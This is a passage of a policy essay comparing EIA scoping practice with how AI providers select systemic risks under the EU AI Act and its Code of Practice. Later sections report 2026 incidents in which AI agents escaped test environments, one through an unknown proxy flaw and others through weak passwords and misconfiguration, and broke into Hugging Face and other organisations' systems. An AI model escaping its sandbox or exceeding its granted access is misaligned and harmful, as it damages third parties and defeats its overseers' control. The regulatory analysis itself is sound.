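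The Commission cannot rewrite a provider's list, but it can ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that expects the Commission to test for a particular harm has a good reason to test for it first.

Outsiders can alert the AI Office to a missing risk. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission introduced a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures, when enforcement began in August 2026. The whistleblower tool could be particularly useful for disputes about scope, because an employee may know of a risk that the company considered and dropped without mentioning it in the Model Report.

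A complainant is still in a weaker position than Sarah Finch, who could take a council to court because it had granted permission on the basis of an incomplete report. No public body grants permission when a provider releases a model, so a court has no such decision to overturn. The complainant depends on the AI Office to take up the matter.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers within a month of gaining them. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in late August that it had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

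Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents model providers in the EU and has dealt with the AI Office on their behalf.

The accounts also differ on who received what. Arab 48 linked the 30 or more replies to safety and security, and added that Chinese firms were among the recipients. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq's version is more plausible, because the chairs estimated that there were 5 to 15 systemic-risk providers, well below 30.

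Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered model security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. None of these accounts mentions a question about how a company chose which risks to assess or why it left one out.

The answers to the questions might still reveal something about scope. Signatories need external evaluators for each systemic risk they identify, with some exceptions, so a full answer on external evaluation would show which risks outsiders had tested and, indirectly, which ones nobody had. Post-release monitoring is also how a provider would discover a risk it had missed. But the AI Office seems to have started by asking how well companies manage recognised risks, which was understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into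 other organisations' systems.

By September the Commission was building secure environments in which it could test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission would not say which models or versions were involved. Such a facility would make Article 92 much more useful, because the Commission could look for an omitted risk without relying on the provider's tests. With a team of a few dozen people, the Commission would have to be selective about what it examined.

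Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was drawing on the Scientific Panel's recommendations. She also spoke of guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Advice on time affects the depth of an assessment, because a two-day test may miss what a two-month test would find. None of the reports from these months mentions a qualified alert.

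### Whether accidents during testing are in scope

In mid-October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, named both companies as recipients. Her description closely matches the August requests, so she may have meant those rather than a new round.

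The requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, so in this case at least it did not accept the companies' own account of what mattered.

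Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion would not help a company whose model was already on the market. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test began to take place in those conditions when the agent broke into somebody else's computers.

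The Code is clearer on this point, at least for companies that have signed it. In its first recital, signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before release. Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, and a company may well see the first signs of it in its own tests. If the narrower reading of the Act is right, the Commission may have no legal power to demand an explanation when an unreleased model escapes, even though the Code's drafters expected signatories to learn from such events.

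## What do developers and AI providers include and leave out in practice?

Nobody knows how often developers in the EU ask for a scoping opinion. Every six years, Member States must send the Commission any figures they have on the number and kinds of projects they assess, the number they screen, and the average length and cost of an assessment. The EIA Directive does not require them to count scoping opinions.

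All 27 Member States submitted their first reports in 2023. The European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), a study by the consultancies Milieu, COWI and Eunomia of how the revised Directive is working, analyses these reports. It also examines 12 assessments closely, each from a different country.

Scoping was compulsory in eight of the 12 countries, and all eight cases produced a published opinion or statement. It was voluntary in the other four, where the developers of an Italian power line, a German railway, a Croatian motorway and a French test of two tidal turbines did not obtain a formal opinion. The French company held regular meetings with the authorities instead.

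Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and the sample was not random because the consultancies had asked outside organisations to recommend projects. Still, these were large projects whose developers had a lot to lose from an inadequate report, and they evidently didn't think a formal opinion was worth having.

The eight countries with compulsory scoping include Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden. None of these four was among the ten newer member states on the scoping handbook's 2009 list. Unless that list was incomplete, compulsory scoping has spread to older members without an EU rule requiring it.

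### How long scoping takes

Scoping took 3.8 months on average in the countries that reported a figure, weighted by their numbers of projects. A 2010 study found 1.3 months, but the questions in the two surveys were different, so scoping may not have become three times slower. Times also varied widely: about one month in Romania, more than seven in Croatia, and anything from a few days to two and a half years in Slovakia.

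The case studies give exact times for eight scoping procedures, two of them for the same Finnish power line.

| Project | National time limit | Who was consulted | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas compressor station, Bulgaria | None | Authorities | 27 |
| Stone quarry, Latvia | 30 days | Authorities | 40 |
| Airport expansion, Poland | 30 days | Authorities | 63 |
| Fuel storage, Luxembourg | 90 days | Authorities | 64 |
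| Geothermal plant, Slovakia | None | Authorities | 71 |
| Power line, Finland (first assessment) | 60 days, or up to 90 with a long public hearing | Authorities and public | 91 |
| Power line, Finland (second assessment) | The same | Authorities and public | 132 |
| Biogas pipeline, Denmark | None | Authorities and public | 172 |

Only the Bulgarian case would have met the Commission's proposed 30-day limit. The Latvian one would have needed the extension to 60 days, and the other six would have taken longer than 60 days. Authorities without a deadline had no legal reason to hurry, so the table doesn't prove that 60 days is too short. But Poland already had a 30-day limit, and its authority took more than twice as long.

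The three slowest procedures were the ones that included public consultation. The Danish figure includes a 30-day consultation and the time the developer needed to review the comments and draft a scoping statement. A short time limit could therefore discourage authorities from consulting residents early.

The European Commission published its proposal without a formal impact assessment, citing urgency. Of the 56 detailed submissions it had received on environmental assessment and permits, 43 came from businesses and their associations. Some contributors asked for clearer guidance on how thoroughly to study biodiversity. Such guidance might save more time than a deadline for the scoping opinion, since preparing the EIA report took 5.3 months on average, compared with 3.8 months for scoping.

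The consultancies did not compare scoping opinions with finished reports, so their figures cannot show whether the opinions made reports narrower. The national replies contain some evidence of omissions. Danish officials blamed delays on reports that lacked assessments required by EU laws on water, the sea and habitats. Eight countries cited missing or poor documents, and ten cited a lack of staff, expertise or other resources.

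An opinion did not always prevent such problems. For the fuel store in Luxembourg, the authorities issued one after 64 days but later required a supplementary report before the public could comment. The opinion may have left something out, or the developer's report may not have fully followed it.

### Why English authorities scope so much in

An environmental consultant in England once sent a planning authority a table of issues, ticked to show which the assessment should include and which it should leave out. The authority moved every "out" tick to the "in" column and returned the table as its formal opinion.

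Snell and Cowell (2006), in *Scoping in environmental impact assessment*, heard this story while investigating why scoping in the UK so rarely removed anything from an assessment. They drew on eight long interviews with consultants and planning officers, 19 replies to a questionnaire sent to 74 people, and a comparison of two scoping reports. All 27 respondents had experience of EIA and took part anonymously. The sample can show how some practitioners reasoned, but it is too small to establish how common each reason was.

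For a wider view, they used a survey by Becker and Wood (2004), *Screening and Scoping in Environmental Impact Assessment, 1999-2002*. According to the data's catalogue entry, the survey used postal questionnaires to try to reach everyone in the three groups studied in England and Wales, rather than a sample, though not everyone necessarily replied. Statutory consultees, in the table below, are the public bodies that the planning authority has to consult.

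| Finding | Planning authorities | Consultants | Statutory consultees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had helped to prepare a scoping opinion (for consultants, a scoping report) | About 70% | Just over 60% | About 70% |
| Thought it important in scoping to determine which effects are significant | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Reported public consultation during scoping | 15% | About 33% | 4% |
| Referred to similar projects | About 25% | 60% | About 25% |

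The first row would count an authority that had written one opinion in three years the same as one that had written fifty, so it doesn't show how often developers request opinions. The second row is more worrying, because half of the authorities did not consider it important to determine which effects were significant, even though that is the purpose of scoping. About 8% also reported not consulting the Environment Agency, which was a breach of the regulations at the time.

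Snell and Cowell's respondents repeatedly said that fear of the courts made people reluctant to leave issues out. If an authority wrongly omits an issue, an objector may persuade a judge to quash the permission, whereas wrongly including one means the developer pays for an unnecessary chapter. Planning officers admitted that they included issues to protect themselves, and some developers did the same to avoid losing a permission they had already won.

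The science also makes it hard to rule anything out early. One consultant pointed out that a rare plant might be growing in the cracks of a site covered in concrete. Someone has to look for the plant to exclude it with confidence, and by then much of the assessment has been done. Several practitioners saw little point in arguing about a subject they would have to study anyway.

Despite this caution, consultants described using a standard list of about ten topics, such as noise, air quality and landscape, which they took from guidance, planning policy and their own earlier projects. Becker and Wood had also found that practitioners worried most about routine planning subjects and least about accidents and the climate. One consultant found it hard to persuade clients to pay for work on climate change, because they saw no direct link to their project and no reason to bear the cost of a problem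 shared with other developments.

Fear of a lawsuit therefore helps mainly to keep in the assessment the subjects that an objector is likely to raise and a court is likely to recognise. After the Supreme Court's judgment on the Horse Hill oil wells, it should push authorities to include combustion emissions, but it would give them much less reason to include an effect that nobody has yet taken to court.

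Public bodies did little to correct the standard list. Snell and Cowell approached six regional offices of two prominent statutory consultees, and only one agreed to take part. The others said they lacked expertise in scoping, although they are supposed to supply it. Planning officers complained that these bodies sent bland or late replies, or commented on whether the project was a good idea.

Most respondents also wanted to exclude the public at this stage. They said that designs were still changing, that residents would mainly object to a building near their houses, and that people would misunderstand what scoping was for. The first reason has some force, because residents cannot say much about how turbines would affect their view if nobody knows where the turbines will stand. The last is less convincing, because officials can be unfamiliar with scoping too. One officer's manager, when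 told that a scoping opinion was due, asked what one looked like.

### Two scoping reports for the same project

In 2003, two bidders for the same redevelopment of army land each sent a scoping report to the same planning authority. The land, the local policies and the broad purpose were the same, so most of the difference in scope came from the bidders and their consultants.

The first bidder wrote 98 detailed pages, with figures and appendices, and even proposed sub-headings for the final report. It did not make clear why its chosen issues were significant, and it did not consider subtler effects such as changes to the local microclimate. The second bidder wrote a shorter report, using a table to rate each subject and give reasons for including it or leaving it out. It considered the microclimate and the waste from the development, then scoped both out as insignificant.

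The planning officer found the second, shorter report easier to deal with. The longer one had drawn many comments from the consulted bodies on the merits and details of the scheme, which were not scoping questions. The officer's view does not show which report led to a better assessment, and one pair of documents cannot show what usually happens. But the shorter report recorded two subjects that its writers had considered and rejected, so an official who disagreed would at least have known what to challenge.

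### Evidence that scoping does remove subjects

A review by the consultancy AECOM was more favourable. Copleston's *Infrastructure planning regime scoping and delivering a proportionate EIA* describes a random sample of 15 environmental reports for major UK infrastructure projects that had received consent. The sample covered about half of all such projects at the time. Without figures and appendices, the reports averaged about 850 pages and 12 technical chapters. The report for a gas pipeline had eight chapters, and the one for the Hornsea offshore wind farm had 25.

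Copleston inferred that developers were successfully scoping out minor issues for some projects. According to *EIA scoping process works research shows*, a news article from IEMA, the professional body for environmental managers, every report covered traffic and landscape, and all but one covered each of cultural heritage, ecology, ground conditions and noise. Five or fewer covered marine mammals, which makes sense because many of the projects were on land. Five or fewer also covered climate change and sustainability.

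That last figure may mean that scoping removed climate from projects where it hardly mattered, or that developers kept to the standard list and never seriously considered it. Some developers may have discussed climate in another chapter. A count of chapters cannot distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show which subjects needed a chapter.

The sample also contains only projects that won consent, though this probably made little difference because only one had been refused by then. AECOM works on such assessments itself, so it has an interest in finding that practitioners scope effectively. Even so, the range from eight to 25 chapters is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone includes everything. Much of the variation comes from the type of project, since an offshore wind farm affects both the sea and the land where its cables come ashore.

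A better test would be to follow each subject through the developer's scoping request, the authority's opinion and the finished report, and then check which effects turned out to be significant once the project was running. Neither AECOM nor Snell and Cowell did this.

In *Is EIA scoping in England effective?*, Hansen found a reason for broad scopes unrelated to the courts. The consultants in her master's research understood that scoping should narrow the assessment, but many found it cheaper to study a doubtful issue than to spend time persuading everyone to drop it. Her article doesn't give the number of people she consulted. The explanation is plausible for a noise survey costing a few thousand euros, but much less so for two years of radar surveys.

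Hansen thought scoping was good at finding possible effects. On uncontroversial projects, it also reassured the developer that the planned contents of the assessment were adequate. She suggested heavier requirements for controversial projects and a lighter procedure for the rest.

Most of this research predates the rule that an EIA report must be based on the scoping opinion, but the concern about excessive scope has continued. IEMA's *Delivering Proportionality in Impact Assessment* (2025) is a journal issue devoted to it. For large solar farms, the Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally significant infrastructure projects technical advice page for scoping solar development* lists the supporting information that could help the Inspectorate agree to leave a subject out. The applicant therefore has to provide evidence that an effect is unlikely to matter.

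An applicant for a major project in England can also narrow the scope after the opinion. The Planning Inspectorate told one applicant that the Inspectorate could not change a published opinion, but that the applicant could still agree with the relevant consultation bodies to drop a subject. The applicant would have to justify this in the final report and, wherever possible, show that those bodies agreed. Anyone who counted only the subjects in scoping opinions would miss these later exclusions.

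### What AI companies' published policies cover

For AI models, outsiders have to rely mostly on documents that the companies chose to publish. The frameworks and Model Reports written for the Code would be the most useful, but signatories do not have to publish them in full. The public can instead compare general safety policies, in which companies describe the dangers they watch for in all their advanced models.

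The five policies below come from companies that have signed the Code. Only Google DeepMind's came out after the Code was published in July 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so the table describes the dated versions, which may differ from what each company does now. "Threshold" means a stated level of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

| Policy | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
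|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) | Threshold | Partly, through automated AI research | Threshold | No threshold |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) | Threshold | Partly, through advanced autonomy | Threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thresholds for biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; other forms under research | Threshold | Left out, to be handled by other policies |
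| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | Threshold | Partly, through automated AI research | Under investigation, no threshold | Left out, with a reason |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Threshold | Thresholds for AI research, and a separate approach to models that resist human control | Threshold | Threshold |

All five policies covered CBRN risks in some form, and four had a threshold for cyber offence. They covered loss of control less consistently, because several companies addressed it mainly through a model's ability to do AI research. That ability is only part of the risk the Code describes, since a model might resist being shut down without being good at research.

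Only Google DeepMind had a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covered models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold is qualitative, so a tester would still have to decide how large a change is "substantial". It is more specific than METR's template for the Code, which left this tier blank.

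OpenAI's policy is the most informative about why a company leaves a risk out. The first version, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, each rated from low to critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

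Under the same policy, OpenAI would track a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. The requirement that the harm be new is similar to the Code's requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities. Excluding a risk because it can't be measured is harder to defend, since the lack of a good test doesn't make a danger smaller. OpenAI had also rated persuasion, if only roughly, just a year earlier.

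In a shorter explanation, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but did not think the capability was well enough understood to include in its commitments. The reason is at least candid, and it may well have been true.

Neither explanation would allow a signatory to leave harmful manipulation out of an assessment under the Code, which requires tiers for it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have added these tiers in their confidential frameworks. Their public policies don't show whether they did, because both companies wrote them before the Code was final and for a different purpose, so a gap in the table is not evidence of a breach.

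### Risks that companies test without setting a limit

None of the five policies sets a threshold for discrimination, privacy or mental health. But companies do test for some of these risks and report the results in system cards, which they publish with new models. The 2025 cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 included results on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer it.

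A good score on BBQ suggests that a model avoids stereotypes when answering short questions. It is much less informative about whether a recruitment tool built on the model would discriminate. The companies also did not set a score at which they would delay a release. So although they published test results on discrimination, they did not give it anything close to the treatment the Code requires for a systemic risk.

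OpenAI widened its safety testing to cover more mental health risks in response to what happened after release. In October 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT every week, it published estimates of how often users showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This is roughly the kind of change the Code expects monitoring to lead to, but OpenAI announced it as a matter of product safety, not as the result of an open identification process.

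System cards are good evidence that a company ran a particular test but poor evidence of what it decided to leave out. If a subject is missing, the company may have rejected it, never thought of it, or tested it and kept the result private. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the list of candidate risks from the open identification process and the reasons for rejecting any of them.

### How online platforms assess their own risks

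The EU's Digital Services Act combines a fixed list with self-assessment, and it has a longer public record than the Code. Article 34 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It lists four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

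A platform must cover every category of risk, but it decides which dangers to examine within each one. An independent auditor then checks its compliance, and the platform must later publish its assessment, though it may remove confidential information. Platforms published the first large batch of assessments in late 2024.

In March 2025, CDT's European branch and a coalition of other civil society groups published a review of that first batch. They found that platforms had concentrated on harmful material posted by users and paid too little attention to risks from their own design, such as the systems that choose what each person sees next. They also complained that the reports contained too little data for outsiders to check whether the safeguards worked. These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, and they could read only the published versions. But the gap they found would suit the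 platforms, because recommendation systems are the platforms' own products and a source of income, while harmful posts are mostly other people's doing.

The Commission has since made a similar complaint about TikTok. In preliminary findings of February 2026, it considered that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being. It also considered that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Well-being was in scope under Article 34, but the Commission found that the assessment left out the evidence most likely to show a problem.

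The Commission's preliminary findings of July 2025 described the risk assessment by Temu, an online marketplace, as inaccurate because it relied on general information about the industry rather than details of Temu's own marketplace. The Commission had organised a mystery shopping exercise, in which buyers pose as ordinary customers, and concluded that shoppers on Temu were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. Temu's approach was similar to a wind-farm developer estimating the number of kites on its ridge from a national average.

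An earlier case began in April 2024, when TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, in particular the risk of addiction among children. Less than four months after the launch, TikTok withdrew the reward programme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

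Preliminary findings are the Commission's provisional view, and the company may still rebut them. The Commission also chooses whom to investigate, so these cases do not show how often platforms narrow their assessments, but they do show that a regulator with its own evidence can find such gaps. Anyone can gather evidence about Temu or TikTok by buying a toy or using the app at midnight. It would be much harder to discover that an AI provider had left out a dangerous capability, because an investigator would first have to know how to elicit it from the model.

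## Should an authority, a fixed list or the provider decide what is assessed?

A provider knows its model best, but it also gains the most from a short list of risks. It should propose the scope, and somebody else should be able to add to it. It is harder to decide whether the additions should come from the drafters of a fixed list, who decide before the model exists, or from an authority that examines the particular model.

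### How a harm becomes something an assessment can measure

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compared assessments of effects on the environment, human rights, privacy and public finances to see what a similar procedure for algorithms would need. They argue that an "impact" is a measurable stand-in for a harm. Somebody has to choose the stand-in, and a poor choice can hide the harm even if the assessment follows every rule.

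*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by the same five researchers for the New York research institute Data & Society, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. The impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on a job. A company could remove the difference by making just as many mistakes about men, but the woman would still miss out on the job.

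Facebook's 2018 human rights assessment for Myanmar shows the same problem on a much larger scale. Critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that had driven 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked from a list of internationally recognised rights and found that Facebook had affected several, including security and privacy. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, their report never mentioned the refugee crisis. It mentioned genocide twice, once about a step Facebook had already taken and once about help it could offer victims. Security was already on the consultants' list, so a longer list would not have fixed this.

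Metcalf and colleagues also describe an "assessor's regress". To check that an assessment covers the right harms, you need to know what the harms are, but the assessment is supposed to identify them. More study helps but never proves the list complete. They conclude that a regulator cannot settle the list alone, because it lacks technical knowledge and contact with the people affected, and that a company cannot judge its own thoroughness. They want regulators, companies, affected communities and independent researchers to reach a consensus, under a body with the power to demand changes.

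Their account of the problem is more convincing than their solution, because a company and its fiercest critics may never agree on which harms matter, or may agree only after the model is obsolete. The authority in the wind-farm example consults others but doesn't need their agreement.

### The case for an authority

An authority's main advantage is that it isn't the applicant. Metcalf and colleagues point out that environmental assessment separates the body that wants to build from the body that judges the effects. In a human rights assessment, by contrast, a company typically commissions the study and then decides which findings to act on.

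An authority can be independent of the applicant without being neutral. A council may want a wind farm's business rates, and the EU wants investment in AI. But an official who favours a project has less to lose from a delay than the company does, and can more easily admit that a subject needs further study.

An environmental authority also brings in local knowledge, for example about a farmhouse that the developer overlooked. An AI model has no neighbours, and the nearest equivalent might be psychiatrists whose patients have become attached to chatbots, or a hospital's security staff. A planning authority already knows which municipality to contact, but the AI Office would have to find these people.

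The most serious objection is that the authority depends on the applicant's information. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

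The Commission's new powers to demand documents and evaluate models have reduced this dependence since August, but only for matters it knows to ask about. It learned of the summer's hacking incidents from the companies, which briefed it before the incidents became public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office may also lack the expertise to decide what is assessed. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Code warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for its work, and they proposed a foresight unit. Without one, officials facing deadlines would probably just check the provider's draft when writing their opinions.

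In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) question why anyone expects lawmakers to become technical experts. Their point partly applies to officials too. A planning officer who can't identify a kite's nest can rely on the nature agency to do it. But someone at the AI Office would still have to notice when two biologists disagreed about a test, and choose between them.

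Delay and defensive over-inclusion are easier to manage. The AI Office grants no permission that a court could quash, so it has less reason for caution than an English planning authority. Officials might still fear being blamed if a risk they had agreed to leave out led to an accident. If they included implausible risks for that reason, assessments would cost more, and the few people who can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities would have less time for plausible risks.

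The applicant accepts some delay but gets certainty early. The company behind the invented companion app would learn in spring, before it designed its tests, that the Office expected a study of emotional dependence, and it would prefer that to finding out three weeks after release.

### The case for a fixed list

Because every signatory must set measurable levels for cyber offence, the AI Office can compare two companies' levels and ask why one tolerates more risk than the other. It can't do this for a risk that only one of them has identified. A fixed list also prevents providers from bargaining over the minimum, for example by offering an especially thorough study of manipulation in exchange for dropping CBRN. Officials therefore don't have to argue the point with a company that has far more lawyers.

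The comparison works only if the companies measure similar things. Two companies could both assess cyber risk because it is on the list, but define their risk levels so differently that their results could not be compared.

Lists also miss some risks, and some of these gaps are predictable. Data & Society describes a "specification dilemma", meaning that a system can cause harm by failing or by working as its makers intended. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a false match, but even correct matches can discourage people from joining a protest, because they know the police can identify them. The four specified risks mostly concern misuse or malfunction: somebody builds a weapon, attacks a network or manipulates an electorate, or people lose control of the model. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely man talking for six hours a day may be working as intended,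 so a list focused on misuse and malfunction could miss the harm it does.

The chairs tried to compensate for the list's blind spots and ageing with the open identification process. Whether this works depends on how much attention the listed risks leave for it. Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessors are most likely to detect the harms for which researchers have developed the best measurements. A list could reinforce this, since companies will pay for tests of the risks they must assess, and researchers will work on what is funded. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that an assessment which looks comprehensive can hide other harms. Regulators once set permissible levels of lead exposure that later turned out to affect children's thinking and behaviour.

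There is little evidence so far that the Code's list has drawn attention away from other risks. Companies' own policies already concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks before the Code was final, so the list may have reflected their priorities more than it shaped them. The Commission doesn't treat the Code's four risks as a complete list, at least in public. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside them, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

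### The case for the provider

The provider has test results that nobody outside the company has seen. It also knows how customers use its current model and which tools it plans to connect to the model next. If the average conversation on its companion app had doubled in length since January, the provider could find out in an afternoon, while an official might not think to ask.

But every risk the company identifies means more work and perhaps a later release. This can shorten the list even if everyone is honest, because a team with a launch date will be too easily persuaded that older models can do the same thing.

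Companies can also gradually give a vague law a meaning that suits them, until their own practice is taken to be what the law requires. Metcalf and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", a term they borrow from the scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh. The Code is vulnerable to it because it often holds signatories to the state of the art, and the leading companies do much of the research that determines what the state of the art is.

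Companies do sometimes look for problems in their own work. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three break-ins. The review shows some willingness to find problems, but it concerned past events, and a competitor's accident had just made it embarrassing not to look. Adding an unfamiliar risk to the list before a launch is a harder test of good faith, because few people outside the company would notice if the risk were left out.

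### Testing the list against the break-ins of 2026

The break-ins allow a rough test of whether a better list would have helped. On 9 July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software weaknesses. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that stored software packages, used it to get from the test environment to the open internet, and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions.

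Anthropic's models got into the three organisations' systems through weak passwords or access points that required no login, without needing an unknown flaw. They could reach the internet because somebody had misconfigured their test environments. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it had guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

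Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that experts thought the OpenAI case illustrated two long-recognised risks, loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. Both are among the four specified risks, so no signatory could have excluded them from its assessment, and an authority choosing subjects case by case would have had nothing to add.

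The definitions fit some of the incidents poorly. Guessing a weak password is much less sophisticated than the attacks the Code's drafters had in mind, and a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise is arguably still following its instructions, though in the wrong place. A provider could study both risks carefully and still not write a scenario for what happened at Anthropic or Google. The drafters could fix this by adding an example.

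The larger gap concerns timing. CSET notes that the Code ties the full assessment to major deployment decisions such as a release. The lighter tests before then don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations. But a cyber evaluation may be the most dangerous thing a company does with a model before release, because it gives the model tools and asks it to attack something. Similarly, if the wind farm's developer had polluted the spring while drilling a borehole to study the groundwater, a report on the finished turbines wouldn't have covered it.

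Measure 4.2 of the Code lets signatories proceed with a model's development only if they judge its risks acceptable, which could have given a careful signatory a reason to check the test environment first. Because their full frameworks are confidential, outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI and Anthropic did this and overestimated their safeguards. Checking for an open internet connection is much easier than anticipating an unknown flaw in a proxy.

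Legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers this stage. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission won't apply the rules during tests, but the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

On the official's reading, the law applies only once the safeguards have failed. That may be enough to investigate a company afterwards, but it doesn't require anyone to assess the safeguards beforehand. Even the duty to report incidents is uncertain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

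A longer list could even have made matters slightly worse. Identified risks usually need external testing, so each addition may mean another organisation running a dangerous model in its own test environment. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that independent evaluators had also lost control of agents.

### A thought experiment: a scoping opinion from the AI Office

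No EU law provides for a scoping opinion on an AI model. Suppose the AI Office offered one anyway, and in 2027 the company behind the companion app requested one for the successor to the model it released in March. The example is invented, except for the existing rules it mentions.

The best time to ask would be when the company notifies the Commission that the model will meet the compute threshold. A company has to reserve the computers before it trains a model, so it will often know this early. A request two weeks before release would come too late to change the tests, let alone make the model safer.

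The difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its training ends, whereas a wind farm has drawings before it is built. The Office would therefore have to answer in stages and attach conditions to its early answers.

| Moment | What the company submits | What the AI Office answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | Planned computation, tools and customers; results for the previous model; every candidate risk, including those it wants to reject; a plan for dangerous tests | Emotional dependence joins the four specified risks. No cyber tests until a separate team has tried to break out of the test environment |
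| During training, if a result passes an agreed level | The result and the company's explanation | The model now edits faces far better than older ones, so intimate images are back in scope |
| After training | The results so far and a revised list | A three-month trial with adult users before release, instead of the twelve months that the psychiatrists wanted |
| After release | Data on complaints and the length of conversations | The scope stays as it is unless use among teenagers rises sharply |

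The rejected candidates would be the most useful part of the submission, because the Code doesn't clearly require a provider to hand them over. The conditions could build on an existing requirement, since a signatory's framework must already estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. The company could use the same forecasts to propose the levels at which the scope should widen.

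The Office would consult the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the tests, and psychiatrists, data protection authorities and a users' organisation about the app. They wouldn't all need the same documents. A psychiatrist should know that the companion remembers months of conversation, but wouldn't need a description of the model's hacking capabilities. Secrecy would still be a problem. The Decoder reports that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would keep access to a powerful model out of the wrong hands, its spokesperson gave no details.

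Several objections could be met by changing the design. If the Office issued opinions only on request, the companies with the most to hide would not ask for one, so the Office would also need the power to issue an opinion without a request. If a company released a new model every two months, one opinion could cover several closely related models, much as the Code sometimes allows a single Model Report to do.

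A provider might also ignore the opinion, since it doesn't need consent to release its model. But signatories already have to take account of what the AI Office tells them, so even a non-binding opinion would have some influence. The Commission could also test the model itself for any risk the provider left out.

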